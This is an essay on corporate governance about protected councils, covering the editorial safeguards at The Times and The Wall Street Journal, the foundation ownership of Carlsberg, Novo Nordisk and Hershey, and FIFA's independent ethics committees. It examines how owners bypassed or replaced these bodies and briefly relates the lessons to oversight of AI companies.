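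Harold Evans, who had edited The Sunday Times since 1967, became editor of The Times soon after the purchase. He and Murdoch fell out over money, staffing and the paper's politics, and in March 1982 Murdoch asked him to resign. Evans refused at first and could have taken the dispute to the independent directors, but he resigned after about a week of public argument, during which his staff were divided over whether he should stay. His deputy, Charles Douglas-Home, succeeded him.

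Murdoch did not dismiss Evans, so he had no dismissal to put to the directors. In 2007, International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors* reported that Evans thought the arrangement had failed to stop Murdoch from influencing editorial matters. Evans was not a neutral witness, but the sequence of events supports him.

### The Wall Street Journal tries a stronger version

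Members of the Bancroft family, who controlled the Journal's publisher, Dow Jones, knew about The Times when Murdoch's News Corp offered to buy the company in 2007. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, they first wanted a separate 12-member board for Dow Jones, with five directors from outside News Corp having the sole right to hire and fire the top editors. The plan would also have guaranteed the jobs of four named people, including the publisher, to whom the managing editor reported.

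News Corp's *Agreement* with Dow Jones, a draft attached to the merger documents, sets up a special committee of five and protects three named editors, but not the publisher. The committee could approve or reject the editors News Corp chose, but could not choose them itself.

As a protected council, though, the committee was well designed. Its members had to be independent of News Corp and of the Murdoch and Bancroft families, and the committee itself judged whether they were. They served staggered five-year terms. When a seat fell vacant, the remaining members chose the successor, and News Corp could object only on reasonable grounds and within ten business days. Only the other members could remove a member. To do so for neglect of duty, they had to be unanimous and give the member 90 days to correct the neglect. The agreement said that disagreement over the committee's decisions did not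 count as neglect.

Terms ended in three consecutive years out of every five. Even if News Corp could have filled every vacancy, it would have needed between one and four years to fill three of the five seats. Members could be reappointed without limit. When the Dow Jones Special Committee (2016) announced a replacement for a member who had died, three of the five original members were still serving after nine years.

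News Corp needed the committee's approval to appoint or remove the Journal's managing editor, the editor of its opinion pages and the managing editor of Dow Jones Newswires. It also needed approval for changes that could amount to "constructive termination", which means making a job so much worse that a court would treat a resignation as a dismissal. The agreement's examples were a large pay cut, a forced relocation and a material change of duties. Editors could appeal to the committee, whose decisions were binding. The committee could hire lawyers and investigators at News Corp's expense and require the Journal to publish the committee's findings. But News Corp kept final authority over budgets.

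News Corp completed the purchase in December 2007. In April 2008 the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned. According to CJR's *WSJ's Committee of the Absurd* (2008), the committee complained that nobody had told it in advance and that News Corp had broken the letter and spirit of the agreement. It then questioned Brauchli, who assured its members that his departure did not involve any issue of integrity. The following month the Journal's publisher, a News Corp appointee, took over his job.

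CJR, a severe critic of the committee, argued that this was the wrong question. It had a point, because the agreement gave the committee a veto over changes to the editor's authority, including authority over news decisions, whether or not anyone had tried to slant a story. If News Corp had been taking decisions away from Brauchli, the committee could have acted without a complaint from him. It is less clear what the committee could have achieved once he had decided to leave.

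### Why the vetoes did not keep the editors

A council with a veto over dismissal can stop the owner from firing an editor, but it has nothing to veto if the editor resigns. The owner can therefore bypass the council's protected outsiders by persuading the editor, who works for him, to leave.

An editor whom the owner asks to resign has good reasons to agree. Editors depend on the owner every week for money, staff and support. A council can stop the owner from dismissing an editor, but it cannot make the owner return calls or approve a foreign bureau. An editor who stays may face years of obstruction, when leaving quietly might have brought a settlement and a good reference. Editors who have lost the confidence of some of the newsroom, as Harold Evans had at The Times, are in an even weaker position.

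The constructive-termination clause was meant to cover resignations under pressure. Its logic resembles that of *Airgas*, where the Delaware Supreme Court treated a shortened term as a removal. But Airgas was willing to sue, as Lisa Cook was at the Federal Reserve, whereas Brauchli told the committee there was no problem. He may have meant it, since new owners and editors often part for ordinary reasons. However, an editor who had agreed to leave quietly would say the same thing, so a council that relies on the editor's word cannot tell whether the editor was forced out.

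The committee asked for earlier warning. According to Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism, News Corp agreed to amendments that require timely notice of potential changes and committee approval before any action that might lead to an editor's removal. The amendments also protect whoever does the editors' jobs, whatever their titles. This is an improvement because the committee can talk to an editor early in a dispute, before the editor has a settlement to protect. But it still depends on News Corp recognising and admitting that a conversation might lead to a removal.

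A stricter rule could bar any exit payment until the council had interviewed the editor privately and approved it. The council can also use its power over the next appointment. The Journal's committee could have refused to approve a new managing editor until it was satisfied about how the last one had left. That would not have brought Brauchli back, but it would have made his resignation much less useful to News Corp. It would also have left the newspaper without a permanent editor during a change of ownership, which a committee that cared about the paper would be reluctant to do.

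### What a share adds to a promise

| | Reuters | The Times | The Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected council | 14 to 18 trustees | Independent national directors | Special committee of five |
| Source of its power | A share in the company, plus contracts | Conditions of a minister's consent | A contract |
| Power over the editor | Consultation only | Approval of appointment and dismissal | Approval of appointment, dismissal and changes to the job |
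| Who could change the rules | The company, with the trustees' consent | The government | The company and 80% of the committee |

The Journal's agreement was a strong contract. The committee could ask a New York court to order News Corp to comply, not just to award damages, and anyone who bought the Journal had to accept the same terms. But the committee still had to go to court against the company that paid each of its members $100,000 a year, and News Corp would get its way if the committee did nothing.

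The founders share at Reuters meant that Thomson could not complete its purchase until the trustees agreed, so the trustees could have blocked it by doing nothing. The trustees' rights are in the company's articles, its basic constitution, so they apply even to a hostile buyer who has signed no agreement with them. Foundations that own a majority of a company have a stronger form of this protection, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also gets its power from a special class of shares.

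A founders share, however, gives power over votes and sales, and an owner can make an editor's job very difficult without either. Thomson Reuters need only consult the Reuters trustees when it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief, so they have less power over the post than the Journal's committee has. The founders share would be of little use if a Reuters editor fell out with Woodbridge. The trustees can also choose not to use it, as they did when they exempted Woodbridge in 2007.

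The share's strongest protection is that Thomson Reuters would need the trustees' consent to change the rules. The Times's undertakings were legally binding, but Murdoch had made them to the government, so the government could waive them. In February 2022 the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, released his company from them at its request.

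## Foundations that own companies: Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and Hershey

The Danish brewer Carlsberg, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the American chocolate maker Hershey are each controlled by a foundation that holds most of the votes. The foundation elects the commercial board, which cannot dismiss it. It can always outvote the other shareholders, whereas the Reuters trustees hold one special share and can outvote a buyer only in certain circumstances.

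In Denmark, a foundation that owns a company is called an enterprise foundation. Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) gives its legal definition as a self-governing entity whose assets are irrevocably separate from the founder, whose board acts independently of the founder, and in which no outsider holds property rights. A foundation therefore has no shareholders who could sell it or vote out its board. This protects it from a hostile commercial board, but leaves the question of who chooses the foundation's directors and who can remove bad ones.

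### Who fills the seats

When the brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, he asked the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters to appoint five professors from among its members as the board. The Academy still elects all five directors. Under the foundation's charter, they serve five-year terms and must leave at 70 or after 15 years in total. One term ends each year, so someone who controlled the Academy's elections would still need two to three years to replace a majority.

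The Academy is an outside nominator, although the foundation supports it financially. The charter requires an annual grant to the Academy, in an amount the foundation's board decides, and gives it three floors of a Copenhagen building rent-free in perpetuity. In return, the Academy approves the directors' fees. The brewery has no say in the elections. Its closest involvement is recommending candidates for two of the five seats on a committee that oversees the Carlsberg Research Laboratory.

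The Novo Nordisk Foundation has no outside nominator. Its *Articles of Association* let the elected directors choose new ones by a two-thirds vote. Terms last one year and all end together, and directors must leave at 75. According to the foundation's *FAQ* on governance, it has seven elected directors, who under a guideline should not serve more than 12 years. Two must have experience from companies in the Novo group, and a majority of the seven must be independent.

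Employees of the Novo companies elect three more directors for four-year terms. These three are the only members the board did not choose, and the articles bar them from helping to choose the others.

The directors fill the seats themselves, so the one-year terms give the company no chance to replace them. The terms mostly affect relations among the directors, because a majority can drop a difficult colleague at the next annual meeting without giving a reason.

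Milton Hershey, who had no children, gave his fortune to a school for orphans in Hershey, Pennsylvania. The Hershey Trust Company manages the school's endowment, which includes a controlling stake in the chocolate business. The endowment also owns the trust company, so the people who run the trust company control the shares in it. The same people have traditionally run the school as well, and they choose their own successors.

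| | Carlsberg Foundation | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Hershey Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | The Academy | Elected directors choose seven, employees three | The sitting trustees |
| Limits on service | Age 70, 15 years | Age 75, guideline of 12 years | Ten years, under a 2016 settlement |
| Outside body that can remove members | Danish Business Authority | Danish Business Authority | Pennsylvania courts, usually at the attorney general's request |

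### Carlsberg's shrinking ownership requirement

Carlsberg merged with United Breweries in 1970, and the foundation's charter then required it to own at least 51% of the merged company's share capital. The foundation's wealth therefore limited the company's growth, because whenever the company wanted to sell new shares, the foundation had to buy enough of them to keep at least 51% or stop the sale.

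The foundation loosened the rule twice. From 2007 it had to own only a little over 25% of the capital, as long as it kept 51% of the votes. The next year Carlsberg issued new shares and, together with Heineken, bought the Scottish & Newcastle breweries. In 2013 the foundation dropped the minimum for capital and kept only the requirement to hold 51% of the votes.

A company can separate votes from capital by issuing two classes of shares, and Carlsberg's A shares carry ten times as many votes as its B shares. Suppose the foundation held only A shares and everyone else held only B shares. If its share of the capital is *x*, its share of the votes is

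10*x* / (10*x* + 1 − *x*).

This reaches 51% when *x* is about 9.4%, so the charter would allow the foundation to control Carlsberg with less than a tenth of the money invested in it.

The changes went through the foundation's own directors, who must unanimously propose any charter amendment, which the Academy and the foundation authority must then approve. The foundation also kept its majority of the votes throughout. But its share of the capital could shrink, and an owner with 10% of the capital bears only a tenth of the financial loss from a bad decision it imposes on the other shareholders.

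The change the foundation made in 2000 is more troubling as written. The charter forbids the foundation from ever putting its 51% of the votes in Carlsberg A/S at risk. But it allows Carlsberg A/S to move the brewing business into a subsidiary. The foundation's board may then give up control of that subsidiary, through a merger or a share issue, if it thinks this is necessary to preserve the Carlsberg brand and keep the business competitive. The foundation would still control Carlsberg A/S, but that company might own only a minority of the brewing business. The charter requires the foundation to keep enough influence to protect the brand and continue brewing in Denmark.

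Carlsberg came close to using this exception. In 2000 it moved its brewing into a company that it owned jointly with the Norwegian group Orkla. Carlsberg held 60%, and Orkla and its Swedish subsidiary held 40%. Carlsberg bought Orkla out in 2004.

Novo Nordisk's foundation may also give up control of the company in a merger or share issue if its board thinks this is needed to keep the business internationally competitive. Two-thirds of the board and the foundation authority must agree. This is easier than changing Carlsberg's 51% rule, because it doesn't require the Academy's approval. Other Danish foundations have also given themselves more freedom. Between 2010 and 2014 the charters of 118 of them stayed mostly the same, but the number that allowed a sale of the company rose, as did the number with boards that elect themselves.

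### Novo Nordisk: the foundation replaces the company's board

In 2025 a dispute between the protected council of Novo Nordisk's foundation and the company's commercial board ended with the commercial board leaving. Novo Nordisk, which makes the obesity drug Wegovy, had been losing ground in the United States to its rival Eli Lilly. Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* describes how the foundation pressed for more seats on the company's board and a faster change of chief executive. The company then announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had once run the company, joined the company's board as an observer.

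By October the company's board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep most of its directors, while the foundation's board wanted a much larger change. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on 21 October that the sides had not reached "a common understanding" and that chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors would not stand for re-election. The company said its board had considered that the foundation held a majority of the votes.

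The Novo Nordisk Foundation held just over a quarter of the shares but more than 70% of the votes through its investment company, Novo Holdings. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained (Reuters, *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote*, 2025), but its 1.79% stake could not have changed the result. On 14 November the shareholders elected four new directors, with Sørensen as chair.

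Sørensen told reporters that the old board had been "too slow in recognizing" changes in the obesity market, according to BioPharma Dive. This was a commercial complaint that an ordinary majority shareholder could have made. The foundation's purposes include providing a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's business, so the foundation was acting within its mission. But the episode gives no evidence of what the foundation would do if its mission required Novo Nordisk to earn less.

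It also reduced the separation between owner and company. The foundation's principles call for an independent chair at Novo Nordisk, and it describes Sørensen's appointment as a temporary exception. Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) gave the intended term as two to three years, during which he would support the new chief executive and find a successor as chair. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings so that he would not lead all three levels of the group. Bloomberg's *Novo Chairman's Power Grab Leaves No Doubt About Who's in Charge* (2025) was more critical of the appointment.

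After the November vote, only two of the company's five shareholder-elected directors were independent, though later appointments raised this to five of eight, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* page. It is less clear who would check Sørensen, who chairs the foundation. The foundation's board elects its chair every year and could replace him, and he leaves the room when it discusses his position. But he also chairs the committee that nominates the board's elected directors, so the nominations of the people best placed to remove him pass through his committee. Minority shareholders cannot vote on the foundation's board.

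### The Danish foundation authority

Denmark has a public supervisor for boards like this, the Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen), which has overseen every enterprise foundation since December 2014. According to *Erhvervsdrivende fonde*, a guide by the accounting firm BDO, the authority can dismiss individual directors or a whole board if they fail to look after the foundation's purpose and interests. It can also cut excessive fees.

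The Carlsberg Foundation (2025) sets fairly narrow grounds for leaving in its rules of procedure: bankruptcy, conduct unworthy of a director, long illness, and having proved unsuitable for the post. However, "unsuitable" could be read broadly. A bill from the 2025–26 session of the Danish parliament, *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, would let directors judge first whether they must leave and let the authority remove any who wrongly stay. Neither the company nor its shareholders take part in that decision, so a foundation director is better protected than most company directors.

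The authority must also consent to extraordinary transactions that might breach a charter, so it can act before the harm is done. It is more relaxed about independence. According to an answer published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, a board is normally independent if about a third of its members are impartial or an impartial outside body appoints them. Foundations usually achieve this by letting the board choose its own members, by using an outside organisation, or by combining the two. Danish practice therefore accepts both Carlsberg's arrangement and Novo Nordisk's. Self-selection does protect against the founder and the company, as Danish practice assumes, but not against a board that has become complacent.

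A public supervisor also answers to a government. In April 2024 representatives of the Danish government approached the Novo Nordisk Foundation about helping to pay for what became the Green Tripartite, a national plan for farmland and nature. In June the foundation's lawyers asked the Danish Business Authority to confirm that the foundation could take part or else to consent to an extraordinary transaction (Plesner, *Anmodning om Erhvervsstyrelsens bekræftelse eller samtykke til ekstraordinær disposition*, 2024). After press coverage in October, the foundation wrote to the authority again to explain how its board had reached the decision.

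Asking for permission first was careful, but the authority belongs to the Ministry of Business, and the request for money had come from the same government, through the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Even an honest supervisor can find it awkward to refuse in that position. An oversight council that relies on a public authority to protect its purpose should expect the same difficulty whenever the government wants something from the company.

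### Hershey's abandoned sale

In 2002 the Hershey trustees decided to sell the chocolate company. The trust owned about 31% of its shares and 77% of its votes, and more than half of the school's endowment was in that one stock. Most financial advisers would have called this too concentrated. The trustees said the state attorney general's office had earlier encouraged them to diversify.

Hershey was the town's main employer, and residents, workers and former pupils campaigned against the sale. Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general and a candidate for governor, asked the local Orphans' Court, which supervises charitable trusts, to stop it. In early September the court issued a temporary injunction. On 17 September the trustees voted ten to seven to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley and called off the sale.

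*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates from Hershey's share price that cancelling the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholder value, of which about $850 million belonged to the trust. The shares had risen by about a quarter, after allowing for market movements, when news of the plan came out. The share price does not measure the value of jobs or the effect on the town, and takeover hopes may have inflated it. Still, the trust's beneficiary was the school, not the town, and the school's endowment bore a large part of the loss.

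Most of the 17 trustees left within months. The legislature passed a law requiring trustees in Hershey's position to notify the attorney general before giving up control of a listed company. The attorney general can then make them prove in court that the sale is necessary. This is a strong mission lock, but it protects the company's place in the town, while Milton Hershey's deed was about a school.

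The trust could still control the company's board, and in November 2007 it forced out most of the directors after poor results. Novo Nordisk's foundation did much the same in 2025.

### Trustees whom nobody inside could remove

Critics then questioned the trustees' own conduct. In 2006 the trust had paid more than $12 million for a loss-making golf course near the school, far above its appraised value, and a trustee had invested in the course. Critics also objected to the trustees' pay, some of which came from seats on the chocolate company's board.

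Nobody within the organisation could do much about this. The chocolate company could not dismiss its controlling shareholder. The school's staff worked for the trustees, and its pupils were children. A trustee who objected could be outvoted, and the other trustees would choose his successor.

In 2002 the attorney general and the trust agreed on reforms, but in 2003 they replaced them with a weaker agreement. The school's alumni association sued to restore the original. In 2006 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that the association had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the case, because it had no interest of its own in the trust. The attorney general represents the public in such matters, so the official who had obtained the reforms could also agree to weaken them, just as the British government could release Murdoch from his undertakings at The Times.

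The attorney general's office eventually investigated the golf course and reached a settlement in 2013. The settlement included no finding of wrongdoing but set rules on conflicts of interest and pay. In 2016 the office accused the trustees of violating it. Under a second settlement that July, several long-serving trustees agreed to leave and the board accepted a ten-year limit on service.

Imposing a term limit on the Hershey trustees took about a decade, two settlements and a good deal of the trust's money in legal fees. Carlsberg has had a term limit since 2012, when it amended its charter without any accusations of wrongdoing. If Hershey's founder had let an outsider nominate some of the trustees, a colleague the others had not chosen might have questioned them about the trust's purchase of a golf course.

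Attorneys general are also busy, and in Pennsylvania they are elected. Fisher's intervention in 2002 was popular with voters, but the slow work of checking a trust's property purchases wins few votes. Outside enforcement of this kind works best against a dramatic decision that people hear about beforehand, and is much less reliable against gradual misuse, which outsiders usually discover late. The same kind of authority over charities gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California their influence over OpenAI in 2025.

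### Do foundation-owned companies perform worse?

Economic theory suggests that foundation-owned companies should perform worse than others, because the foundation's board members don't get rich from the company's success and no bidder can buy the company if it does badly. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has tested this on Danish data for decades and has mostly found that they do not perform worse.

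*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange and found that the foundation-owned ones did at least as well as the rest after adjusting for risk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and lasted longer. Advocates most often quote this group's finding that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of others. If companies disappear at a constant rate, about 1.3% of the foundation-owned companies and 5.6% of the others disappear each year.

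The survival gap is too large to dismiss, but foundation ownership probably does not cause all of it. Founders tend to give a company to a foundation once it is already successful, so start-ups that fail early are left out of the foundation-owned group. The definition of survival also explains some of the gap. A company that a competitor buys and absorbs counts as gone, even if the sale was good for everyone, and some foundations' charters forbid a sale. Low debt helps a company survive a recession, but a family owner could choose low debt as well. Researchers cannot assign companies to foundations at random, and no law has imposed foundation ownership the way Massachusetts imposed staggered boards in 1990.

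Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of this problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with each other. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), they studied 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured "managerial distance", which is how far the structure separates the foundation's board from the running of the company. Distance is lowest when the same people sit on both boards and highest when the foundation's directors are outsiders who see the company mainly through its results. Companies with more distance were more profitable.

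Their explanation is that distance makes the foundation's directors behave like owners. People who helped make a decision are poor judges of it, and people who depend on the company's managers for companionship and status may not want to judge it. The causation could also run the other way, since a large and profitable company can more easily afford two separate boards. Even so, the finding fits what happened at Hershey, where some trustees also drew fees as company directors, and it gives reason to worry about Novo Nordisk's exception. Carlsberg keeps more distance. Carlsberg Group's *Supervisory Board* page lists the foundation's chair, Majken Schultz, as deputy chair of the brewer, under an independent chair.

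The right distance is less obvious for a council meant to restrain a company. Reading about profits once a quarter may be enough to judge a company's managers as an investor would, but it would not be enough to judge whether a product is safe. Members of a safety council need pay and careers that don't depend on the company, and they also need close access to its internal information.

### How much these cases say about sharper conflicts

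Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that the missions of Hershey's and Novo Nordisk's owners are highly aligned with investors' interests. They exclude both companies from the small group whose guardians can be expected to clash severely with shareholders.

For Novo Nordisk they are largely right. The foundation's first stated purpose is the stability of the business, and the group's profits fund its grants for medical research. The company's troubles in 2025 were as much a problem for the foundation as for any pension fund that held its shares. Foundations that live on dividends have a strong reason to want good financial results, which probably helps explain the results in Thomsen's studies.

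Carlsberg's charter creates at least a potential conflict between brewing quality and profit. It obliges the foundation to use its influence so that the breweries perfect the art of making beer "regardless of immediate profit". But this sets aside only immediate profit, and better beer may well pay in the long run. The foundation has also changed its ownership rule repeatedly, each time giving Carlsberg more room to raise money and expand.

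Hershey fits the objection less well. In 2002 a sale was in the financial interest of both the trust and the other shareholders, as Fried and Reiter's description would predict. This alignment did not prevent a severe conflict, in which the town, the workers and an attorney general successfully opposed the sale. The trustees controlled 77% of the votes and had a plausible case that their duty to the school supported selling, but they could not carry out the sale because a court had the power to stop it.

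For other companies, these cases are better evidence that owners can be secure in their seats than that they will use their power with restraint. Neither Novo Nordisk's directors nor Hershey's could remove the foundation or trust above them, and there is no reason why that should change if the mission were AI safety instead of medicine or a school. But the people who run the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations have not had to decide whether to give up billions of dollars for their mission.

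Most companies could not copy the structure today. Jacobsen and Hershey gave away businesses they already owned, and their successors could rely on dividends. A company that needs tens of billions of dollars from new investors has to persuade them to accept an owner they can never outvote, and they may ask for a way to remove it.

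## FIFA's independent committees, 2011–2017

FIFA, the world governing body of football, is an association under Swiss law, so it has members instead of shareholders. Its members are 211 national football associations, which meet every year as the Congress and have one vote each. Between meetings, the Council sets policy. It has 37 members: the president and representatives of the six continental confederations.

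FIFA regulates football and sells the broadcasting and marketing rights to the World Cup. Its Council fills the role of a commercial board. In 2016 FIFA raised its development funding to $5 million per association every four years, or about $1 billion in all. The associations that receive this money also elect FIFA's president.

### Committees with outside chairs

In 2011, after bribery allegations over the choice of World Cup hosts and the election for FIFA president, FIFA set up an Independent Governance Committee under Mark Pieth, a Swiss professor of criminal law. The reforms that followed split FIFA's Ethics Committee into an investigatory chamber, which gathered evidence against officials, and an adjudicatory chamber, which judged them. An Audit and Compliance Committee monitored the finances. In 2016 FIFA added a Governance Committee, which supervised elections and advised the Council.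 Three of its members also formed a Review Committee, which decided whether candidates for FIFA posts were eligible.

*Good football governance* (2017), a report by the Luxembourg politician Anne Brasseur for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, describes where the first chairs of FIFA's independent committees came from. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union.

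| Body | First chair after the reforms | Who proposed the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Committee, investigatory chamber | Michael Garcia | Interpol, the international police organisation |
| Ethics Committee, adjudicatory chamber | Hans-Joachim Eckert | Mark Pieth |
| Audit and Compliance Committee | Domenico Scala | Independent Governance Committee |
| Governance Committee (2016) | Miguel Maduro | FIFA Council |

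FIFA did not make the outside nominators permanent. Under the statutes it adopted in February 2016, the Council proposed the chairs and members of all these committees and the Congress elected them. Members could serve up to three four-year terms. Only the Congress could remove a member early, which protected members from removal by the Council. But the clauses granting this power listed no grounds for removal, so members had no protection from a Congress that disliked their decisions.

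Cornel Borbély, a Swiss prosecutor, replaced Garcia in December 2014. Under him and Eckert, the Ethics Committee's work led to sanctions against about 70 officials, including FIFA's president, Sepp Blatter, and Michel Platini, the president of the European confederation, UEFA. Their case concerned FIFA's payment of two million Swiss francs to Platini. The Court of Arbitration for Sport eventually set the bans at six years for Blatter and four for Platini. Eckert told the German broadcaster DW, in the interview *Former FIFA Ethics Committee Eckert*, that Blatter never interfered, even after the committee opened proceedings against him.

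### The power to dismiss, May 2016

Gianni Infantino became president in February 2016. On 13 May the Congress, meeting in Mexico City, authorised the Council, for one year, to fill vacant seats on the independent committees and to dismiss any of their members. The resolution passed by 186 votes to one, according to Reuters' *FIFA reformer Scala quits over loss of independence*.

Scala resigned the next day. He argued that the Council could now block an investigation by dismissing the people in charge of it, or by "keeping them acquiescent" with the threat of dismissal. FIFA (2016) replied that he had misinterpreted the decision, which would let the new committees start work and allow the "swift removal of members who have breached their obligations". Inside World Football's *FIFA desperately closes ranks to save ‘independent’ face and Infantino’s reputation* reported that FIFA also said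 removals would follow due process and a request from the committees themselves.

Those limits are reasonable, but the resolution as FIFA (2016) announced it contains neither and covers "any office holder". Infantino later told Brasseur that FIFA needed to be able to act quickly if a member failed in his duties. She accepted this as a reason for a temporary power and wondered why nobody had written it into the text. The Council apparently never used the power, but Scala's objection did not depend on its use, because the threat of dismissal alone could be enough to influence members. The Ethics Committee investigated Infantino himself and cleared him in August 2016, three months into the year in which the Council he led could dismiss its members. There is no evidence that this power affected the result, but it gave outsiders a reason to doubt a decision that may have been correct.

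A higher voting threshold would not have stopped the resolution. It received 186 votes, 88% of FIFA's entire membership, and amending FIFA's statutes requires three-quarters of the associations present.

Scala's resignation also let his opponents fill his seat. When a committee member resigned, the Council appointed a replacement to serve until the next Congress. An outside body had proposed the first holder of the post, but the Council chose the Slovenian auditor Tomaž Vesel to replace Scala. Editors who resigned from The Times and The Wall Street Journal had also given the papers' owners the chance to choose a successor.

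### The ruling on Vitaly Mutko

Maduro, a Portuguese law professor and former Advocate General at the European Court of Justice, owed his post largely to Infantino, who had approached him. He later described his time at FIFA to British members of parliament (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2017).

Vitaly Mutko, a Russian deputy prime minister, wanted to stand again for the FIFA Council a year before Russia hosted the World Cup. FIFA's code of ethics required political neutrality, and FIFA regularly acted against governments that interfered in their national associations. Maduro thought it absurd to treat a minister's letter to an association as interference but not a minister running one.

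According to Maduro, Infantino told him he was worried about the effect on the World Cup but did not expressly ask for a particular ruling. FIFA's secretary general, Fatma Samoura, then flew to Brussels with Vesel to see Maduro. Maduro testified that she asked him to find a way to declare Mutko eligible, because otherwise the World Cup would be a disaster and Infantino's presidency would be in question. The committee declared Mutko ineligible anyway. Infantino objected by email that the committee was applying the rule retroactively, and Maduro answered that the rule had always existed but nobody had enforced it.

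Infantino gave Brasseur a different account of these contacts. He said he had doubted that the rules covered Mutko's case, had thought it his duty to say so, and saw the discussions as a normal exchange between institutions. FIFA carried out the decision once the committee had made it. Brasseur took no side, but suggested that Infantino would have done better to make an open statement to the committee. That seems right, since a president may well have a legal argument that an independent body should hear, and putting it in writing lets everyone see that it is a legal argument.

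Maduro did not believe that he lost his post only because of the Mutko case. His committee had also challenged the confederations over their own elections. FIFA required each confederation to elect at least one woman to the Council, but some had created a single "female position" and entered women only for that seat, so no more than one could be elected. Maduro testified that when he asked the Asian confederation to let women stand for the other seats, the head of its electoral commission replied that "All positions have already been agreed and negotiated".

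### Not put forward again, May 2017

The six confederations whose elections Maduro was overseeing also influenced the choice of committee members. Their presidents sat on the Council as vice-presidents and helped draw up the list of committee candidates for the May 2017 Congress in Bahrain.

On 9 May the Council left Borbély, Eckert and Maduro off that list. Borbély and Eckert learned this from news reports after landing in Bahrain, according to Inside World Football's *Borbely and Eckert accuse FIFA of politicising Ethics*. Eckert said that Samoura had publicly supported their renomination a few weeks earlier and that Infantino never explained the decision to him. Two days later the Congress approved the new names, and Maduro recalled more than 90% voting in favour. The vote replaced 13 of the Ethics Committee's 15 members. In the following months three members of the Governance Committee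 resigned, including Navi Pillay, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

Maduro's case is odd because the Congress had elected him only a year before, and FIFA (2017) had announced in January that members of standing committees, including his, served for four years. In later defending the 2017 list, FIFA did not explain why his seat was open. Whether his term had ended made little practical difference, since the Congress could have removed him at any time.

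Borbély and Eckert called the decision "clearly politically motivated" in a statement that Associated Press (2017) quoted. Borbély said several hundred cases were still pending.

### FIFA's reasons

FIFA (2017) answered that the new candidates were recognised experts who better reflected the "geographic and gender diversity" of a world organisation. In a rebuttal of Brasseur's report, FIFA (2018) added that the confederations had proposed candidates, FIFA had added the sitting members to the list, and everyone had agreed on the final version before the Council and Congress voted. It also pointed out that under the old system four of the five committee chairs had been Swiss or German, when the president was Swiss.

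FIFA, with members on every continent, had good reason to look beyond two neighbouring countries for its judges, and Brasseur herself favoured term limits. The new chair of the adjudicatory chamber, Vassilios Skouris, had been president of the European Court of Justice for twelve years. The new chair of the investigatory chamber, Maria Claudia Rojas, had led Colombia's Council of State. Brasseur met both and had no doubts about their integrity. Infantino also argued that evidence from American investigators, more than the Ethics Committee's own efforts, had led to many of the bans. Brasseur agreed that this evidence had helped, though she thought it played no part in the case against Blatter and Platini.

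Diversity does not explain why FIFA had to replace nearly the whole Ethics Committee in one day. It could have appointed some members from other continents and asked the chairs to stay long enough to hand over their files. Brasseur also doubted that Rojas suited the job. Rojas had no background in criminal or financial investigation. She also spoke neither English nor French, the languages of almost all the documents, so she would depend on FIFA's secretariat.

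The unanimous vote that FIFA cites is weak evidence that the associations supported the list. Maduro said that several European associations had told him privately they were dissatisfied, and he understood why they had not voted against it. They would have lost influence by opposing a list that the president and all six confederations had agreed on.

The Council could replace Borbély and Eckert without dismissing them, because their terms were about to expire and it decided whether to nominate them again. The rules barred it from removing them during a term, except in the year after May 2016. Almost all the terms ended together, so the Council could replace both chairs and most of the members with one list. Non-renewal is also easier to defend in public than dismissal, because nobody has to prove misconduct and the member has no right to another term. Infantino could say that the mandates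 had ended, which was true of Borbély and Eckert.

### If only the terms had been staggered

If the 15 seats on the Ethics Committee had come up for election in groups of four, four, four and three, one group each May, a Council that began replacing members in May 2017 could have filled three or four seats that month. It could have filled eight, a bare majority, by May 2018, or by May 2019 if the group of three had come up in either of the first two years.

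A majority mattered less on these committees than on a company board, however. Three members of the adjudicatory chamber could decide a case, and in some cases its chair could decide alone. The investigatory chamber supplied the cases, so a Council that wanted fewer of them would mainly have needed a different chief investigator. If Borbély's term had ended in 2017 and Eckert's in 2019, Eckert might have had few cases to decide in his last two years.

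Staggered terms would have preserved the committee's knowledge of its cases. The old and new chairs never met to hand over. Brasseur notes that Rojas, before she had learned about all of Borbély's files, told the press there were no ongoing investigations of Infantino. The Guardian had reported two preliminary inquiries, one into Infantino's campaign expenses and one into an African confederation election. Brasseur stresses that this does not mean he did anything wrong, only that Rojas might have spoken without knowing all the facts. If 11 or 12 of the old members had stayed, some would probably have known about Borbély's files. Borbély could not easily share what he knew after he left, because FIFA told the British parliamentary committee that it would enforce his confidentiality agreement if he gave evidence.

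Brasseur's draft resolution asked FIFA to keep at least a third of the members in office at each renewal to ensure continuity. The rule would have done that, but it would have done little for independence. On a committee of 15, the Council could still have replaced ten members at once, and those who stayed would have known that their own renewals depended on the same Council.

### If only an outsider had nominated

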